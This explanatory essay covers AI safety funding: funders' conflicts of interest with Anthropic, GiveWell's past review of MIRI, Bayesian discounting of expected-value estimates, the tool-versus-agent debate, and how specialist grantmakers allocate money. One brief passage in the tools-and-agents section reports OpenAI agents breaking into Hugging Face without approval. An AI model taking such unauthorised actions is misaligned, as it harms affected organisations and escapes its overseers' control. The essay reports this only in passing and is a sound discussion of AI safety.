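AI safety charities often test, criticise or try to regulate AI companies. If their funders own part of those companies, a charity that does its job well could reduce the money available for its work. This is the main argument that funders have a conflict of interest, and some do have ties to these companies. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president.

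Kevin Bass, a hostile critic of Anthropic, makes the most extreme version of the argument. Bass (2026) claims that the value of the Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures' foundation grew from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that the stock now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's money supports METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass concludes that neither can let Anthropic fail. In his account, Anthropic's growth pays for more warnings about AI, the warnings create demand for regulation and outside evaluators, and the same funders then pay the evaluators. He describes METR as on Anthropic's payroll.

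That last step goes too far, since a grant from a shareholder isn't a payment from the company. The incentive is also weaker than Bass suggests. Suppose a charity with a $10 million budget finds a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models. Its report would probably have little lasting effect on a company worth over $1 trillion, and even less on the charity's future grants. A more plausible danger is that the funder dislikes the report and doesn't renew the grant, or that staff avoid the subject because they fear this. It could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because grantmakers may find the arguments of friendly organisations more convincing.

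Bass also predicts the opposite distortion from Campos and Schiff. Bass thinks the money makes safety groups too alarmist, because fear helps Anthropic. Campos and Schiff worry that ties to the industry make funders too gentle with it. Both distortions could occur in different charities, but a critic needs to say which one the evidence should show, because otherwise any report, harsh or mild, would count as proof.

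The best-known reply came from a spokesperson for Tuna and Moskovitz, who told the New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it themselves. They did not disclose which nonprofit. If the account is accurate, they no longer get richer when Anthropic does. That answers the charge of greed fairly well but not the charge of dependence, because a nonprofit that holds the shares can give more when the price rises. If it is the foundation that pays for AI safety grants, as Bass believes, the transfer moved the conflict of interest closer to the charities. Naming the nonprofit and publishing a schedule for selling the shares would help much more.

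Moskovitz also says that he and Tuna invested to promote safety. A New York Times excerpt in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes several social media posts in which he worries that Anthropic, and AI generally, are advancing too fast for society to control. An investor who wanted only a high share price would have had good reason to keep quiet in the week of the listing, so the posts are some evidence that he had other motives. But a grantee deciding whether to publish a damaging report also has to think about the people who handle its application.

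Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This is a more direct conflict of interest, because a regulated company is funding advocacy about the rules without a foundation in between. Personal ties can also create conflicts. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined MATS, a programme that Coefficient has funded since 2019. Readers can therefore discount his praise of MATS, but having someone else decide its grants would be a stronger safeguard.

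None of this proves that a funder has suppressed a finding or rejected a good critic. But the appearance of independence has practical value in a field where results are so hard to measure, because a donor who can't check a charity's research has to rely partly on knowing who paid for it.

### What the grants would have to show

Defenders of the movement can point to one good example in Coefficient, which published its funding bar, compared it with GiveWell's and moved money towards the higher one. That is close to how a donor following the movement's principles would act. The example would be stronger if Coefficient also cut a large commitment after its own figures no longer justified it, because it is easy to spend more when one expects to be richer. Anthropic's donors could set a similar example by making grants promptly and publishing their reasons, and by including some causes in which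 they had no earlier interest.

It would be unfair to say that Anthropic employees who have given little by the end of 2026 are falling short, because they have mostly had no chance to give. The criticism will have much better support if most of their pledged shares are still in donor-advised funds two years after the lock-up ends, without any stated plan, or if the founders reduce their 80 per cent pledge after the share price changes. Donors could also fall short in their choice of recipients. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children, and Anthropic has committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits. Neither appears to be the result of an impartial search for the best use of money, but the second is a company's gift to its home region, and both are tiny compared with what the founders have promised.

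The strongest version of Gleiberman's view is that the movement's leaders care about global health only because it appeals to newcomers. The GiveWell commitments count against this, since $4.5 billion over three years would be a very expensive way to attract recruits. They aren't evidence against her claims about what organisers told newcomers in 2011. Her view would become somewhat more plausible if global health funding collapsed after 2028 while AI budgets kept growing. Researchers would have to look at the total from all donors, since Coefficient has said it hopes others will take over.

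The most useful evidence on the conflict of interest would be grant renewals. Several AI safety charities will eventually publish something that embarrasses Anthropic. Researchers could compare their renewals with those of similar charities that criticised OpenAI, Google or no one. If the charities that criticised Anthropic lost funding more often, and the funders' written reasons didn't explain the difference, the worry about bias would have solid support for the first time. Funders would need to publish rejections as well as grants, at least anonymously, because otherwise researchers couldn't distinguish a charity that lost its funding over an unwelcome report from one that never applied again.

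## Why GiveWell has not recommended AI risk organisations

GiveWell has never recommended a charity that works on AI risk. The main reason now is that its researchers study only global health and development. But from 2010 to 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a close interest in one such charity, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He decided not to recommend it because he doubted its plan and its staff, although he thought its cause was promising. By 2016 he was running an organisation that gave money to MIRI.

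### What GiveWell asks of a charity

GiveWell uses four criteria for its grants: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. Ideally, the evidence comes from several rigorous studies whose results are likely to hold for large populations. When GiveWell estimates room for more funding, it counts only money that the charity would not have raised anyway. To be transparent, a charity has to agree to a long investigation and let GiveWell publish the results, including any bad news.

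Giving a child preventive malaria medicine costs about $7, but GiveWell's grants to its top charities from 2022 to 2024 averaged about $4,500 per life saved. Most children who get the medicine would have survived without it, so an evaluator needs good trials to know how many deaths it prevents. Nobody has run such a trial on an AI safety charity's papers or training courses.

GiveWell sets even stricter criteria for its list of top charities, which now has only four programmes. *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2025) requires that GiveWell has already directed a lot of money to a programme and seen it work at scale. The programme must also offer a high likelihood of significant impact, not a small chance of an enormous one. The case for it must usually rest on the direct good it does, rather than on what donors might learn from it. An excellent AI safety charity could fail all of these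 tests.

GiveWell chose its strict criteria partly so that other people could easily trust its recommendations. It acknowledges that there may be many better opportunities that don't meet the criteria.

All the money GiveWell directed in 2025 went to global health and development, including 39 per cent to malaria, 12 per cent to vaccination and 3 per cent to programmes to raise the incomes of very poor people. None of the 67 organisations it supported works mainly on AI risk. GiveWell says that it has limited capacity for other causes, and that donors can already do a great deal of good per dollar through health programmes in poor countries. Limited capacity is a weaker reason than it used to be, now that its researchers spend more than 100,000 hours a year on their work, but they would need quite different skills to judge a paper on AI.

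GiveWell also warns donors that a charity it doesn't recommend may still be doing great work. GiveWell (2017) told readers with different values, such as people who care greatly about farm animals, that they might find better opportunities elsewhere. The absence of AI charities from its list is therefore no evidence that they do less good than mosquito nets, because GiveWell hasn't compared the two.

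### Early doubts about the Singularity Institute

After readers had asked about the Institute several times, Karnofsky gave his opinion of it in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

In a discussion with the philosopher Nick Beckstead underneath the post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He distrusted stories with no serious evidence behind them, in which the stakes were so large that donating seemed necessary however unlikely the story was. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic unless you hand over a few dollars. If you simply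 multiply the harm by its probability, a big enough threat always justifies paying.

Beckstead compared reducing extinction risk to voting. In some American states, a single vote has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet it would be odd to call voting a Pascal's mugging. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With about 7 billion people alive at the time, that would save seven lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

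Beckstead's calculations work only for someone who is confident that the Institute's chance of success exceeds some minimum. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put it above any threshold, however low. He also complained that the arguments for such charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about their proposals or staff.

#### The 2011 interview

In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for more funding. The review could have ended there under GiveWell's criteria, but Karnofsky went on to ask what he should tell existing donors, and whether the Institute was a "hold" or a "sell".

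He agreed with many of the Institute's most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence. But most of the famous people who ought to understand the subject seemed to ignore the Institute, and he saw few achievements that would impress an outsider. He suggested that it prove itself by producing something harmless and useful, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The Institute was reluctant, because publishing general knowledge about how to build AI might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

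That reply was reasonable, but it makes the Institute very hard to evaluate. A bed net charity loses nothing by publishing its results, but if an AI safety charity's best work is too dangerous to publish, donors can't tell it apart from a charity that has no good work.

Louie Helm, of the Institute, objected to the interview. He complained that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, that Murray did not know the organisation's plans or finances, and that it was a lie to call the conversation an interview with the Institute. Karnofsky answered that he had written to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, who arranged the meeting with Murray. Murray, Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had all seen the notes before publication and sent comments or corrections. Helm then said he hadn't known any of this. The procedure was fair, but Helm may still have been right that Murray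 was a poor choice. The Institute later told Karnofsky that it had room for more funding, but by January 2012 it had not explained how it would spend the money.

Karnofsky also talked to Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and found none. In the transcript published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. He conceded that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when they would be needed, and Karnofsky said this was exactly his problem.

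### Why GiveWell discounts large estimates

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so high. He gave his general answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

He began with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same adjustment would lower the first restaurant's average to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

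Karnofsky wanted donors to do something similar with charities. Before looking at any estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good charities usually do. Statisticians call this a prior. The donor should then combine the prior with the estimate and give more weight to whichever is more certain. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

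adjusted value = (*m* ÷ *s*² + *x* ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²),

where *m* is the mean of the prior, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely charities vary), *x* is the estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an AI charity does 100 units, but the estimate is very rough, with an error of 10. A well-studied health charity has an estimate of only 5, with an error of 1. The adjusted values are:

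AI charity: (1 + 100 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 100) = 2 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 2

Health charity: (1 + 5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 3

The health charity ranks higher, although its original estimate was a twentieth of the AI charity's. With the same error, the AI charity would need an original estimate above 203 to rank higher.

The formula also deals with Pascal's Mugging, at least under Karnofsky's assumptions. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is always as large as the claim, then a claim of *X* units has an adjusted value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so a bigger threat makes the mugger less persuasive. A donor who only assumes that the claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be false would value it at 0.0001 × *X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases. Karnofsky concluded that discounts that look very cautious can still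 be far too small.

He also had a practical reason for discounting rough estimates, which was to encourage charities to be open. If donors always gave to the charity with the highest estimate, charities would gain by announcing ambitious programmes and hiding details that might lower the figure.

Donors can accept this argument and continue trying to maximise expected value. GiveWell still uses expected values to choose between programmes. Karnofsky objected to multiplying several guesses together and treating the answer as the expected value.

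#### How much depends on the prior

The example changes completely if charities vary more than the donor assumed:

| | Estimate | Error | Adjusted value if *s* = 1 | Adjusted value if *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI charity | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Health charity | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The AI charity ranks higher whenever the standard deviation is above about 1.8. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, found the same sensitivity to spread with real charities. He took a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 per cent. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry later noticed that he had forgotten to discount the $100 estimate,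 but the result still depends on the spread.

Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates and said that Giving What We Can already did so informally, but he objected to the shape of the prior. He argued that even health programmes don't follow the usual curves, because some do harm and others pay for themselves. He thought the curves were quite wrong for cases like Pascal's Mugging.

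The shape of the distribution of charity values matters even more than its spread. A bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 makes a charity worth 100 units practically impossible. If one charity in a million is instead worth 100, and the rest follow the original curve, the AI charity's adjusted value jumps from 2 to almost 100. This is because an estimate so high would require either that rare charity or an error about ten times the normal size, and under a bell curve an error that large is far less likely than such a charity.

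But evaluators do make huge mistakes. If one ordinary charity in a thousand is mistakenly given an estimate of about 100, these mistakes outnumber the exceptional charities by about a thousand to one, and the adjusted value falls back to about 1.1. So the argument depends on whether very high estimates come more often from exceptional charities or from mistakes. In global health, GiveWell had usually found more unwarranted optimism the longer it examined an estimate. Nobody has a comparable record for AI risk, so donors must guess how often such estimates are right.

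Karnofsky accepted that he couldn't write down his own prior. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let other people argue with it, because a formula simple enough to check would leave out most of what he knew. He admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) goes further and rejects the attempt to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities, including in Bayesian corrections like this one.

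The optimiser's curse in that title is another reason to distrust the highest estimate on a list. Suppose two charities are each worth 5, and an evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 3 or 7. The estimates are right on average. But the evaluator recommends whichever charity looks better, and three times in four at least one of them gets a 7. The recommended charity's estimate therefore averages 6, although its true value is 5. With ten such charities it averages almost 7. A donor who picks the speculative project with the highest estimate from a long list will usually pick one that somebody has overestimated.

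Intuition can also fail. In the same discussion, Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, defended Karnofsky's reliance on judgement. He said that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war, and he doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity that reduced such risks and one that relieved poverty.

### Karnofsky's review in 2012

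Karnofsky published his full review of the Institute in May 2012. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend it, but the detailed arguments were his own. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, saw a draft, as did Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna.

The Institute wanted to build what it called Friendly AI, a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals that would suit humanity. Its designers would specify those goals mathematically in a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, before switching the machine on. Karnofsky thought such a machine would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its designers believed they had succeeded. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complicated plans usually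 fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, whereas an agent would carry it out. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route and the driver decides whether to take it. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, like nearly all the software he knew. In his view, a very capable tool could even help people work out how to make agents safe, which would make the Institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

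His remaining substantive objection was that the Institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a fairly specific way. Less general systems might first change the world so much that theories written in 2012 would no longer apply, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

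Nobody had done this kind of work before, so a donor was betting mainly on the staff, and a good plan would not have been enough. Karnofsky found the Institute's arguments unclear and its endorsements weak. He saw no sign that its staff were unusually rational, although they taught rationality to others, and they seemed to spend most of their time on activities other than AI research. Two former employees had also stolen $118,000 from the Institute, almost a quarter of its annual spending, and he thought it had not properly explained the theft in public.

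He still called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside in a donor-advised fund until better organisations appeared. He also listed things that could change his mind, such as impressive achievements or clear support from respected people, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

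### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and said he had begun fixing the problems before the review came out. Since September 2011 the Institute had set up a proper donor database, written a strategic plan and started publishing monthly progress reports. At least three staff members now checked the bank accounts regularly. A court had ordered the former employees to repay the money, and the Institute had recovered several thousand dollars of it. Muehlhauser claimed only that the Institute was finally reaching a basic level of competence.

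He defended the time spent on outreach because the Institute had to find supporters before it could get the few million dollars a year and the unusual mathematicians that a serious research team would need. He also thought reforming the Institute would be easier than starting again, because it had already attracted donors and learned how to work on a strange subject. He thought that withholding money while waiting for something better would waste that support and experience.

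Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI might well fail, but he argued that other people would eventually build powerful AI anyway and that failing to try would be worse. He also denied that the Institute's case depended on one detailed forecast. He said that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds. These claims are much easier to accept than the Institute's fuller scenario, but they are less useful to a donor because they support almost any competent research on AI safety and give no particular reason to fund the Institute.

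Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) addressed the remaining objection. It argued that a tool that only gives advice still needs a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some standard for good advice, and that its designers can get any of these wrong. In one example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Requiring the advice to be accurate or understandable doesn't remove the problem, because people may be unable to check it. For example, they may have to trust a program's prediction that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

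Yudkowsky also disputed that most software needs a user's approval to act. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own stability controls, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People notice the software that displays suggestions because the rest runs out of sight. Programmers avoid requiring human approval wherever they can because it takes time and often adds little.

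### Tools and agents since then

Yudkowsky was right about where AI would go, and Karnofsky's "tool" has failed as a forecast of how people would use advanced AI. Leading companies now sell systems that write and run code, use other software and work for long periods without checking in at each step. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took actions that nobody had approved.

His technical point has held up better. He argued that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps, so programmers could leave out the second. Much like his tools, the chatbots that became popular in the early 2020s answered a question and then stopped. Developers turned the same kind of model into agents by connecting it to other software and letting it run repeatedly. The steps were separate, as he said, but this offered little protection because it also made tools easy to turn into agents,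 and there was a lot of money in doing so.

The Institute was also wrong to expect that designers would write down an AI's goals mathematically. Today's models acquire their behaviour through training on enormous amounts of data. Karnofsky had warned that theories made so far in advance might not fit the systems people built, and he was largely right. But the broader claim Muehlhauser defended, that powerful systems may not do what their makers want, looks much stronger than it did in 2012.

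A donor who followed Karnofsky's advice therefore avoided an organisation with serious weaknesses but may have given too little weight to its warning. The review doesn't show whether a gift in 2012 would have done much good. That depends on how much the Institute's early work influenced the people who later built the field, which is still hard to measure.

### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

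GiveWell had started looking beyond its usual charities before the 2012 review. GiveWell Labs, its experimental arm, would consider any kind of project in any field, and global catastrophic risks were already on its agenda. GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) described two research processes with different criteria, one of them for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. The more experimental work became the Open Philanthropy Project, which Karnofsky led.

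He kept talking to the Institute, which took its present name in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what. Yudkowsky was going to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI next, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser and two colleagues were handling administration and organising workshops, and others were working on mathematics. This programme was more definite than the one Murray had described, but it still fell far short of the record GiveWell expects of a health charity.

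Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015 and reviewed MIRI at length the following year. It had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research but still gave it $500,000. In 2017 it committed another $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results. The second grant was more than seven times what MIRI spent in 2011.

The doubts about MIRI's research in 2016 resembled those of 2012, so Karnofsky had not simply reversed his opinion. But Open Philanthropy could fund a project that would probably fail if success would be valuable enough. It could also make a modest grant, watch what happened and give more later. GiveWell can do neither with its top charities list, because it is telling thousands of strangers that each charity on the list is a reliable place for their money.

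GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated on 1 June 2017, after more than a year of planning. GiveWell sold assets and transferred staff to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC, and the GiveWell board members without a conflict of interest unanimously approved the deal. But Open Philanthropy continued to fund GiveWell's recommendations.

### Whether GiveWell's method could ever recommend such a group

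*Why GiveWell can't recommend MIRI or anything like it*, a post from around the time of Open Philanthropy's first grant, compares GiveWell to a man who looks for his wallet under a street lamp because the light is better there. Six of GiveWell's seven top charities at the time worked on health, and the seventh gave cash to poor people. The post argues that research on AI might do far more good, but that GiveWell could never find out because its method can assess only what is easy to measure.

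Karnofsky had already conceded part of this in 2010, when he agreed with a reader that GiveWell's standard methodology couldn't handle Friendly AI and said he hoped to expand the kinds of work GiveWell did. The claim is plainly true of the top charities list today, because a charity is eligible only if it runs one of GiveWell's priority programmes for the global poor. MIRI would therefore be ineligible regardless of the quality of its research.

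The claim is much weaker as a description of GiveWell's staff and reasoning. One reply to the post pointed out that Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, had published a 4,000-word evaluation of MIRI. Another suggested that recommending MIRI alongside the Against Malaria Foundation would have diluted GiveWell's brand, because donors wanted recommendations that GiveWell could defend in public. A third commenter thought GiveWell cared little about appearances and would have recommended whatever it believed was best. The 2012 review supports the third commenter, at least about Karnofsky, who said he would probably try to raise more money for the Institute if new arguments persuaded him.

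GiveWell now funds unproven programmes as well as proven ones. Its All Grants Fund can pay for research, policy work and experiments that may well fail, and in 2025 GiveWell gave $11.3 million to a health organisation's incubator for new programmes. A group that trains AI safety researchers may be no harder to evaluate than some of these projects. GiveWell excludes such groups because it has chosen to work on global health, and it could choose differently while still taking evidence into account.

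Even so, AI charities would start at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, doubling the AI charity's estimate from 100 to 200 raises its adjusted value under Karnofsky's formula from 2 to just under 3, still slightly behind the health charity. Keeping the estimate at 100 but halving its error raises the adjusted value to 4.8. An AI charity that wanted to satisfy a sceptical evaluator would therefore do better to make its claims more certain than to make them bigger. For instance, it could publish predictions about its own work or ask outside experts to judge its research.

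GiveWell no longer has a team that would read the results. When it separated from Open Philanthropy, the people who had reviewed MIRI went with Open Philanthropy, which was set up to advise very large donors. GiveWell still directs readers who want riskier, longer-term opportunities to the arguments of Open Philanthropy, its former project, but warns them that Open Philanthropy "does not have official recommendations for individual donors".

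## How specialist grantmakers choose AI safety organisations

Specialist grantmakers decide, largely in private, where most of the money for AI safety charities goes. They read applications, ask people they trust about the applicants, and usually publish little beyond each grant's recipient and amount. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (one of the EA Funds) work roughly like this. Founders Pledge publishes its recommendations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a formula to combine its advisers' opinions.

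### The case for private judgement

AI safety funders can't learn from their results as malaria funders can, because nobody observes the catastrophe that a grant helped to prevent. They can count citations or meetings with congressional staff, but a charity can raise those numbers without making anyone safer. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for large donors, warns that very few signs reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. Applicants also have an incentive to oversell themselves. Someone who knows the subject may be able to judge the ideas in a proposal regardless of how well it presents them.

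Some of the most useful information is hard to publish. A former colleague may tell a grantmaker in confidence that a founder misleads people, but wouldn't say so in a public review. One commenter in the online discussion of *Lightcone Commons* said they had seen people win grants who they thought had personality disturbances. Publication can also be a problem when a policy group doesn't want its opponents to read its plans for the next session of Congress, or when a research group is studying how to make a model dangerous.

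Grantmakers also have to fund people before there are results to judge. Suppose a funder gives ten new groups $100,000 each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does work that the funder would have paid $5 million for. The $1 million was well spent, but anyone reviewing the grants one by one would find nine failures. A funder that had to defend each grant in public might wait until a group had a record, and by then the group might have run out of money.

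These are good reasons to keep references and political plans private, but much weaker reasons for not telling applicants what the funder is looking for. The lack of measurable results is also a reason to doubt the experts' judgement, since people usually acquire good judgement by finding out when they were wrong. Making 200 AI safety grants without ever learning which ones helped may make a grantmaker more confident without improving their accuracy.

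### From application to decision

Coefficient invites applications through requests for proposals, which are public notices describing the work it wants to fund. For AI governance, its published criteria cover six things:

- whether the planned activities fit the applicant's theory of change, meaning its account of how the work would reduce the risk
- the applicant's record on similar projects
- its judgement when making decisions under uncertainty
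- its awareness of what could go wrong
- whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals
- whether the project is the right size for the programme

Coefficient says that it weighs these factors "holistically", and it gives no points or weights. Its staff investigate applicants and recommend grants to Good Ventures and other donors, who make the final decision. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky reviewed it, later moved to Coefficient to work on AI governance. In late 2024 he wrote that Coefficient regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, each with their own preferences and restrictions. The staff working on AI often disagree about which grants to recommend, and they have never decided by majority vote.

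The Long-Term Future Fund assigns each application to one of its managers, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. Each score reflects a manager's overall opinion, and managers do not score the plan, staff or budget separately. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.67, which is above the earlier threshold but below the current one.

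The threshold depends on how much money the fund has. When donations were uncertain, Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, announced that it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it would otherwise have made.

In early 2019 the fund explained many of its choices, which its managers had reached through a mix of independent voting and discussion. More recently it has published sample lists of the grants it would make with budgets of different sizes. The lists help applicants see that the managers mostly like research and training. But when the fund turned down an applicant in March 2024, it sent a standard letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback.

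Longview investigates possible grants and takes the promising ones to its donors. Its website lists some of the questions it asks. When it recommends a grant, it gives donors numerical predictions of the main outcomes, with its estimate of how likely each one is. This is excellent practice because donors can later compare the predictions with what happened. Publishing past predictions, with names removed if necessary, would let outsiders judge Longview's forecasting too.

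Founders Pledge also leaves the final decision to its members, but anyone can see which charities it recommends. This makes its judgement easier to criticise than the judgement of a grantmaker who shares its reasoning with only a few donors.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn on his grants, using a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Several people study the same applications, and a computer combines their opinions without requiring them to agree. It works in these steps:

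1. A charity applies, and its application doubles as a request for a speculation grant, a quick payment that arrives before the main decision. People chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers approve these grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity that receives one is guaranteed consideration in the main round, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
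2. Tallinn chooses a group of recommenders. They declare their conflicts of interest and can't allocate money to a charity if they have one.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for every charity they want to fund, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the charity receives more. In a 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. They could also rate the option of keeping money for a later round.
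4. The recommenders meet to discuss their biggest disagreements, which the software helps them find, and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
6. The computer simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to whichever charity has the highest value on their own curve, counting what it has already received from everyone.
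7. Tallinn looks at the results and can make final adjustments.

#### An example with three charities

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $50,000 and give it away $10,000 at a time. Ana thinks the first dollar to a research lab is worth 10 units of good and the first dollar to an advocacy group is worth 7.5. Ben thinks the first dollar is worth 8 units at the lab and 7.5 at a training programme. Each of these values falls by 1 for every $10,000 the charity receives from either of them. Ana thinks the training programme is worthless, and Ben thinks the same of the advocacy group.

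| Turn | Ana's $10,000 goes to | Value to Ana | Ben's $10,000 goes to | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab | 10 | Training | 7.5 |
| 2 | Lab | 9 | Training | 6.5 |
| 3 | Lab | 8 | Training | 5.5 |
| 4 | Advocacy | 7.5 | Lab | 5 |
| 5 | Advocacy | 6.5 | Training | 4.5 |

Ben likes the lab best, but Ana goes first and gives it $10,000, which lowers its value to him from 8 to 7. He therefore starts with the training programme. The lab and the training programme each end up with $40,000, and the advocacy group gets $20,000.

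Now suppose the donor trusts Ana more and lets her direct $70,000 and Ben only $30,000. If they take turns until Ben's money runs out, the lab gets $50,000, the advocacy group still gets $20,000 and the training programme gets $30,000.

A committee that averaged the two sets of curves and spent the whole $100,000 accordingly would make a more conventional choice:

| Method | Lab | Advocacy | Training |
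|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, with equal budgets | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Turns, with $70,000 for Ana and $30,000 for Ben | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Averaged curves | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Averaging favours the lab because both recommenders like it. Taking turns gives more to a charity with one enthusiastic supporter, which is useful if the best AI safety projects look strange to most experts. But a bad project may also need only one recommender's support to get funded.

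#### How people can game it

Ben can do better by lying. If he says the lab is worthless, he gives all $50,000 to the training programme. Ana then gives $40,000 to the lab and $10,000 to the advocacy group. The lab receives as much as before, but $10,000 has moved from the charity Ben thinks is useless to one he likes. The method therefore depends on the recommenders being honest about what they value. One recommender from 2021 thought his colleagues had all tried to cooperate, but no one could have told this from their curves alone.

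Charities also have a reason to ask for too much. Suppose the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the charity can plausibly say it could use. If that amount is $100,000, a dollar added after the first $50,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar. If it is $1 million, the same dollar is worth 95 per cent as much, so the simulation will give the charity more. The 2021 recommender noticed this effect and thought people only partly corrected for it. He advised applicants to ask for a lot of money and have a credible plan for spending it, though he would have preferred a system that didn't reward this.

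He also found that there was more money available that year than good projects to spend it on. No single recommender would have spent the whole $9.6 million, and a competent charity with a clear story could get funded without anyone being very excited about it. In that situation, recommenders mostly have to reject bad applications, which is much easier than ranking good ones when there isn't enough money to fund them all.

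### What the 2025 round funded

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders allocated $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track about using AI to help disadvantaged people, and three on a Freedom Track about preventing AI from concentrating power. Recommenders could fund applications from any track.

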